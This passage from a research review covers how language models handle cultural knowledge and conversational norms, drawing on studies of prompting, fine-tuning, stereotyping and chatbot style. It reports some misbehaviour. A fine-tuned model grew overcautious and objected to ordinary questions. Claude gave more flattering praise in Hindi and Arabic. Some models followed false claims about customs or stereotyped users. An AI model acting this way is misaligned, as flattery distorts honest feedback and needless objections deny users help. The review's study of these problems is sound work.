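The scores measure ability in a statistical model that accounts for each question's difficulty. An increase of 0.7 raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 67%.

| Language | Neutral questions, local − English | Cultural questions, local − English | Corrected advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −0.44 | +0.48 | 0.92 |
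| French | −0.37 | +0.42 | 0.79 |
| Bengali and Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Nepali and Telugu | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |

The corrected advantage was positive in 98% of combinations of model and language. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local languages give better access to local knowledge, but that the models' weaker command of those languages often hides this benefit. Their method assumes that translating a question doesn't change its difficulty. The cultural questions were originally in the local language and the neutral ones in English, so any damage from translation lowers English scores on the cultural questions and local-language scores on the neutral ones. Both increase the corrected advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations of the cultural questions, but models may also have seen the originals in training, which would increase the corrected advantage too.

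Other results favour English. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) found that English was often the more coherent language for extracting cultural knowledge from models, and in *CultureScope* (2025) every model became less accurate about Spanish-speaking cultures when the questions switched to Spanish. *x1* (2026), however, reports that models reasoning in a culture's language recalled fewer facts about it, but the share that were correct was 6 to 8 percentage points higher. In the tests of everyday norms in 16 societies, prompting in local languages improved results modestly, but Arabic prompts did not help the models tell Algeria from Saudi Arabia. Either the models lacked the knowledge or prompting in Arabic was not enough to elicit it.

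Models often give more local answers when a prompt names the country than when it is written in the country's language. GPT-4o answered orange when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green. Veselovsky and colleagues found that adding "I live in" and the country to an English prompt usually produced at least 10 percentage points more local answers than a prompt in the local language without the country. They also averaged the difference in activations between prompts with and without the country, and added it to the activations for new questions. A difference computed from questions about people's names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43% to 67%. Names contain no information about cities, so the knowledge of cities must have been in the model. The task was easy, though. Each question paired a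 local answer with an American one, so steering the model away from American answers was enough, but the researchers report a similar improvement with options from several cultures. Khanuja and colleagues also brought out rarer cultural concepts by altering features inside a model, without adding any text about the culture.

### What further training reveals

Training changes a model's weights, so a gain may come from new knowledge or from better use of knowledge the model already had. The training examples that more than doubled Llama 3 8B's taarof score included proper replies, so the model could have learned to refuse at first from those examples alone.

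The taboo study shows both effects. After training on answers that explained the taboos, Qwen3-8B recognised and respected 75% of them in English, up from 29%. Most of the improvement came from taboos that the model had previously recognised but broken. The share of taboos that Llama 3.1 8B did not recognise also fell, from 20% to 6%, so it had either learned new ones or become better at answering questions about them.

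A model can also commit fewer violations by becoming indiscriminately cautious. Training Qwen3-8B only on questions with a hidden taboo cut its violations from 68% to 22%, but its accuracy on direct questions about taboos also fell, from 76% to 69%, because it had become too quick to object. Adding questions based on the World Values Survey to the training data reduced this problem.

Testing a model on countries that its training left out is a better way to tell whether the training taught it new knowledge or revealed knowledge it already had. Arif and colleagues trained three models on answers about 67 countries and tested them on new situations from the same countries and from eight others. The table gives the share of answers that followed the custom when the prompt named only the country.

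| Model | Countries in training, before → after | Other countries, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6% → 70.4% | 60.2% → 67.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.9% → 73.9% | 62.5% → 70.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 73.7% → 78.2% | 73.7% → 77.3% |

More than half of Llama's gain and about 80% of the other two models' gains carried over to countries that the training never mentioned. Direct lessons about the eight countries in the training cannot explain those gains, so the training may have taught the models to use what they already knew. It may also have taught them customs that the eight countries share with their neighbours, or made their advice less American. Training on correct answers did not make the models rely on their own knowledge, since they followed false claims about customs more often afterwards. The share of cases in which Llama gave the right advice despite such a claim fell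 from 17% to 6%. It rose to 85% only when the training included examples of false claims and their corrections, and it rose just as far for the countries left out of the training.

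## Whose norms a dialogue system should follow

Even a model that could apply every society's customs would need a way to decide which to follow with a given user. Researchers make that decision when they choose which answers to mark as correct, and most use the average or most common answer in a country. That standard has obvious faults, but it's harder to say what should replace it.

### Countries as a stand-in for cultures

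People in the same country often follow different customs. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted an answer for a region if at least four of the five gave it. Of these questions, 132 had an accepted answer in all five regions, but only 52 of the 132 (39%) had the same answer in every region. For instance, the usual gift for new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, and clothes in the east and west.

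The 39% probably overstates the differences between regions. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about festive fabrics, and they had only five people per region. Suppose people in two regions both favored the same custom over another by 60 to 40. If both samples reached the threshold for an accepted answer, they would still support different customs about a third of the time. But for each of the remaining 479 questions, at least one region had no accepted answer, so the five regions are not culturally uniform either.

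Madhusudan and colleagues also asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose between the regional answers without telling them which region each came from. The models chose answers from central and northern India 30% to 40% more often than expected. A chatbot designed to follow "Indian" manners may therefore suit some Indians better than others.

The main defence of country surveys is that they are the best data available. Cheng, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Compass*, call the country a "practical proxy" for cultural context, but accept that some purposes need a larger or smaller group. The World Values Survey and the survey of everyday norms each use the same questions in dozens of countries, and comparable data on every region, faith and social class would be hard to find.

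A country's majority view can be useful even when many people disagree with it. Suppose 70% of people in country A think a guest should refuse a first offer, but only 20% in country B do. A chatbot that follows the majority in each country suits 70% of users in A and 80% in B, while one that always accepts the first offer suits 30% and 80%. Following each country's majority is better than ignoring the user's country, but it still fails 30% of users in A, and the survey average doesn't show which users they are.

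The World Values Survey releases individual respondents' answers, with details such as age, education and occupation. Researchers could therefore compare a model with the whole range of answers in a country, or with the answers of one group, instead of with a single number for the country.

### Shared languages and mixed backgrounds

Languages match cultures even less well than countries do. Arora and colleagues could leave out English, Spanish and Arabic, which many countries share, but a dialogue system can't. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday topics and rated how human-like it seemed. Nigerians and Americans both used English, but Nigeria was in a group of six countries that averaged 3.98 out of 5, while the United States was in a group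 of four that averaged 3.29. The experiment measured how people see a chatbot, not their manners, but it shows that users who share a language can respond differently to the same system. Chatbots using Arabic also could not tell Algerian norms from Saudi ones.

Many people also belong to more than one culture. In the taarof study, heritage speakers of Persian scored between native speakers and non-Iranians. A chatbot that treated a woman raised in Toronto by Iranian parents as simply Iranian or Canadian would often misjudge her, and knowing her nationality or the language she writes in would not fix this.

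### When a profile becomes a stereotype

Giving a chatbot more details about the user can make it treat people as typical members of a group. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this for values, though not for ways of talking, with 1,000 people who had taken part in the World Values Survey. Seven models answered 55 of the survey's questions in three conditions: with no information about the person, with a profile (age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status), and with a simulated conversation in which someone with that profile asked for career or investment advice.

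The match in the table is the correlation between the model's answers and each person's answers, averaged over people. The last two columns give the share of people whose answers were further from their demographic group's typical answers than the model's were.

| Model | Match, no information | Match, profile | Match, conversation | Closer to group, profile | Closer to group, conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
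| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54–0.57 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 80% | 40% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.55 | 55% | 44% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that profiles improve the match by erasing individual differences, since the share for people is only about 50%. But that baseline comes from replacing each person's answers with those of another member of the same group, who by symmetry is closer to the group's typical answers than the original person about half the time. A chatbot that copied another group member's answers would therefore get a perfect score on this measure, even though it would be poorly personalised.

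A sensible forecaster would also produce a high share. Someone who knows only facts such as a person's age, education and continent will make the smallest errors by guessing close to the group average, and most individuals are further from that average than the guess is. The lower shares after a conversation are not clearly an improvement, because GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek matched people less well after a conversation than with no information. Their answers may have moved away from the group without getting closer to the person. The best evidence of harm comes from a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. A profile lowered its match from 0.60 to 0.55, yet its answers were closer to the group in 69% of cases.

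Assuming that a person matches their group's average is reasonable in a forecast but can be insulting in a conversation. According to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), Llama assumed too much when users said they were Hispanic, replying partly or entirely in Spanish. Another model, OLMo, often ignored users' stated race and mentioned books and films about Black people to users from other racial groups.

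### Whether people want a machine to talk as a person would

A user might not want a machine to talk the way people in their society talk to each other, even if it knew exactly how they do. Miehle, Yoshino and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Communication Idiosyncrasies in Human-Computer Interaction*, tested this early on with spoken dialogue systems, which at the time chose from prepared sentences. In an online survey, 65 Germans and 46 Japanese imagined that they were caring for a father who drank too little. At each turn, they watched videos of an animated agent giving different versions of a reply and chose the one they preferred. The agent spoke English, with German or Japanese subtitles.

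A direct version was "Offer him tea instead of water," and an indirect one was "Offering tea instead of water can help." Some versions added background information, such as why tea is a good choice. At the end, the agent praised the user either for a personal achievement or for helping the family. The researchers based their predictions on existing accounts of German and Japanese communication styles.

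| Average number of times chosen | Germans | Japanese | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct wording (4 questions) | 1.89 | 1.17 | more by Germans |
| Background information (5 questions) | 3.77 | 3.67 | more by Germans |
| Praise for helping the family (1 question) | 0.66 | 0.43 | more by Japanese |

Only the prediction about directness held. Half of the options were direct, so choosing at random would give an average of 2. By that measure, the Germans had no clear preference, while the Japanese preferred indirect wording. Both groups usually wanted background information, and they did not differ significantly in the style of argument they chose. The result on praise was significant, but in the opposite direction from the prediction. Miehle and colleagues suggest that people who take caring for family for granted don't need to hear that it helps the family. That is plausible, but the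 finding rests on one question. Women made up 65% of the German group and 17% of the Japanese group, although men and women differed significantly only in how often they chose background information.

The study is a reason for designers to be careful with textbook descriptions of a culture. A preference for indirectness seems to apply to machines too, but a designer who relied on Japan's reputation for group loyalty would have chosen the less popular praise.

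People may also want a different relationship with a machine. In *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people about an ideal future AI. Participants rated how important it was to control the AI and to feel connected with it, then chose between paired descriptions, such as an AI with emotions and one without.

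| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Preferred an AI with emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Preferred an AI that takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |

The groups differed much more on connection than on control, and the Chinese participants also considered control important. The African Americans' average for connection was more than two-fifths of the way from the European American average to the Chinese one, so a single "American" preference would describe neither American group well. But Ge and colleagues asked about imagined systems for purposes such as managing a home or protecting wildlife. They did not test a chatbot, so the participants' wish for connection does not show how a chatbot should phrase a refusal.

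After talking to a chatbot in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' first experiment, 76% of participants said they would prefer a more human-like system. In a second experiment, with 2,400 people in six countries, the researchers gave some versions of GPT-4o a human name, informal language and a varying response speed, and made some versions warmer and more sociable. In exploratory comparisons, Brazilians responded well to the human-like versions and were more inclined to use the chatbot again. Japanese participants were less inclined to use it again when it had the human-like presentation without the added warmth. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and none followed a particular society's etiquette. Still, the results suggest that making a chatbot more like a person won't please users everywhere.

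### Norms between people and norms for machines

Cheng and colleagues classify norms partly by who is interacting. Norms between people govern how the user behaves toward others, and a chatbot can break one by giving bad advice, such as telling a dinner guest in Egypt to finish everything on the plate. Norms between people and AI govern how the chatbot addresses the user. Some norms apply in both cases, such as a Canadian norm against bringing up personal wealth or relationships uninvited.

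The taxonomy has five other dimensions. Two are the culture and the situation in which a norm applies. Another two are whether the norm concerns behaviour, belief or language, and whether its wording prescribes or describes a practice. The last is why people comply, which may be because of law or social pressure.

The researchers tested models on norms from NormAd, the etiquette collection by Rao and colleagues, generating 40 prompts for each norm. The prompts combined four kinds of request, such as asking for a recommendation, with five scenarios, and each combination appeared both with and without the country's name. In some scenarios the user challenged the norm or nudged the model to break it, and in one the norm was irrelevant. One model then picked out the norms relevant to each prompt, and another judged whether the tested model's reply broke them.

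| Violation rate | Between people, no country | Between people, country named | Person and AI, no country | Person and AI, country named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 22% | 16% | 23% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Naming the country produced a clear improvement only in Gemini, and only on norms between people. All three models broke fewer norms of Western countries such as Sweden than of Eastern ones such as South Korea. These models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers wrote some prompts to provoke violations, so the rates don't estimate how often the models would break norms in ordinary use. Human experts had not checked the judges' verdicts.

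The figures for norms between people and AI have a more basic problem. NormAd describes how people treat each other, and a language model decided which of its rules a chatbot should also follow. Cheng and colleagues point out that people may expect more deference from a machine, or care less about reciprocity. A violation in the last two columns therefore means a chatbot departed from human manners, which its users may not mind.

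The distinction also clarifies the taarof results. The models in that study played human colleagues and guests, so the study tested norms between people. An Iranian might well want a chatbot to explain when to refuse an offer of lunch, but find it absurd for the chatbot to practice taarof itself when thanked.

### What chatbots already do

Users influence how a chatbot talks without asking it to. Chang and Wang (2025), in *Convergence, Reciprocity, and Asymmetry*, studied conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. They sorted words into more than 100 categories, such as pronouns or words about obligation, and measured style matching in each category:

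match = 1 − |U − C| / (U + C + 0.0001)

U is the share of the user's words that fall into the category, and C is the chatbot's share. If pronouns make up 12% of the user's words and 8% of the chatbot's, the match is 1 − 0.04/0.2001, or about 0.80. Identical shares give a match of 1.

The researchers also tested whether one side's word use in a turn helped predict the other's in the next. With users from the most individualist countries, the user's words predicted the chatbot's in 72% of categories, compared with 64% for the least individualist. The chatbot's words predicted the user's in only 33% and 37% of categories, respectively. Chang and Wang conclude that chatbots adapt to users more than users adapt to chatbots, and that chatbots adapt more to users from individualist cultures.

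The first conclusion is believable, since a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has written. The second is weaker, because a group with more conversations will produce more statistically significant predictions even if the chatbot adapts to everyone equally. Classifying users by country of birth also puts some migrants in the wrong group. Chang and Wang further report that styles converge during a conversation, because the match rose faster than average in 58 of 98 categories, but roughly half would do so whether or not styles converged.

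Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, is a much larger study of a newer system in everyday use. It covers 309,815 conversations with three versions of Claude in the 20 languages people most often use with it. Claude itself labelled which of 339 "values" were present in each conversation. Many of these, such as warmth and brevity, describe a way of talking more than a moral outlook. The researchers reduced the labels to four scales and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

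Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it used more polite language and humour and more often praised the user's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential and brief in Arabic. The four scales account for only 15% of the variation in the labels. Some of the warmth may come from polite phrases that are routine in Arabic or Hindi but that Claude labelled as warm.

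Anthropic did not choose these differences deliberately and does not know how much of the variation is desirable. Politer phrasing could suit the norms of Arabic conversation. Praise is more worrying because it can change the substance of an answer. Anthropic gives the example of a business plan that might seem better to someone who asked about it in Hindi than to someone who asked in Russian.

A chatbot's opinions seem to vary less with language than its manner does. The Argument, a magazine, put questions from the World Values Survey to chatbots in six languages, including Hindi and Arabic, and mostly got the same liberal, secular answers. An Arabic speaker may therefore get a warmer conversation with a chatbot whose views are no closer to those common in the Arab world.

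### The choices open to a designer

The simplest policy is to use one default style for everyone. This has the great advantage of being fair, since two people with the same business plan get the same criticism. But no style is culturally neutral, and a default that seems plain and friendly in one country may seem curt or overfamiliar in another. The users who have to adjust will mostly be those whose norms had the least influence on the model.

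Adapting to the user's language requires no personal information, because the user has already chosen the language. It can also work well for norms that depend on set phrases, as the gains from Persian prompts in the taarof test suggest. The strongest objection is that a system can infer too little about people from the language they use. Someone writing in English may be in Lagos or London, or may find that a chatbot works better in English.

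Adapting to a stated nationality would distinguish the Nigerian from the Briton, but it risks caricature. In the closest test, *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) put 600 questions from an online advice forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5. The models answered either in one of 12 languages other than English or in English as a "native speaker" of that language. With the persona, they used more friendly and positive words than in the language itself, but their advice was less concrete and less considerate of the other person's feelings. They also favoured confrontation more when they had to choose a course of action.

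One question was about a boyfriend who answers all criticism with "I didn't mean to". Answering in Korean, GPT-5.5 suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to help the relationship. When told to answer as a Korean speaker writing in English, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. This difference shows that designers can't expect an instruction about identity to have the same effect as a change of language. Won and Hu did not ask Koreans which advice they preferred, so the experiment can't show which was more suitable.

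Adapting to the individual user is the only automatic method that can handle differences within a country, and chatbots already pick up some of a user's style. But adapting takes time, and a user's style can be misleading. For example, someone may write bluntly because they are using a second language, yet be hurt by a blunt reply. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (2024) also warns that personalising answers without telling users can cause harm, since they can't correct a guess they don't know about.

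A dialogue system can ask users which norms they prefer instead of guessing. A user can say whether they want frank criticism, and can change their mind later. But people follow many conversational norms without being able to state them, and some norms stop working once someone asks about them. For example, a host who has to say whether an invitation is sincere can no longer offer one just to be polite.

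The best choice of norms depends on whether the chatbot is giving advice about other people or choosing its own way of talking. The user's own culture is often the wrong standard for advice about dealing with other people. A German who wants to know how to answer a dinner invitation in Tehran needs Iranian norms. Country-level knowledge is a reasonable starting point if the chatbot says that families differ. If the user hasn't said where the dinner is, the chatbot should ask. There is much less reason to base the chatbot's own style on the user's nationality. A moderate default that users can easily change would respect their preferences better, as long as changing the tone doesn't affect how honestly the chatbot judges their work.
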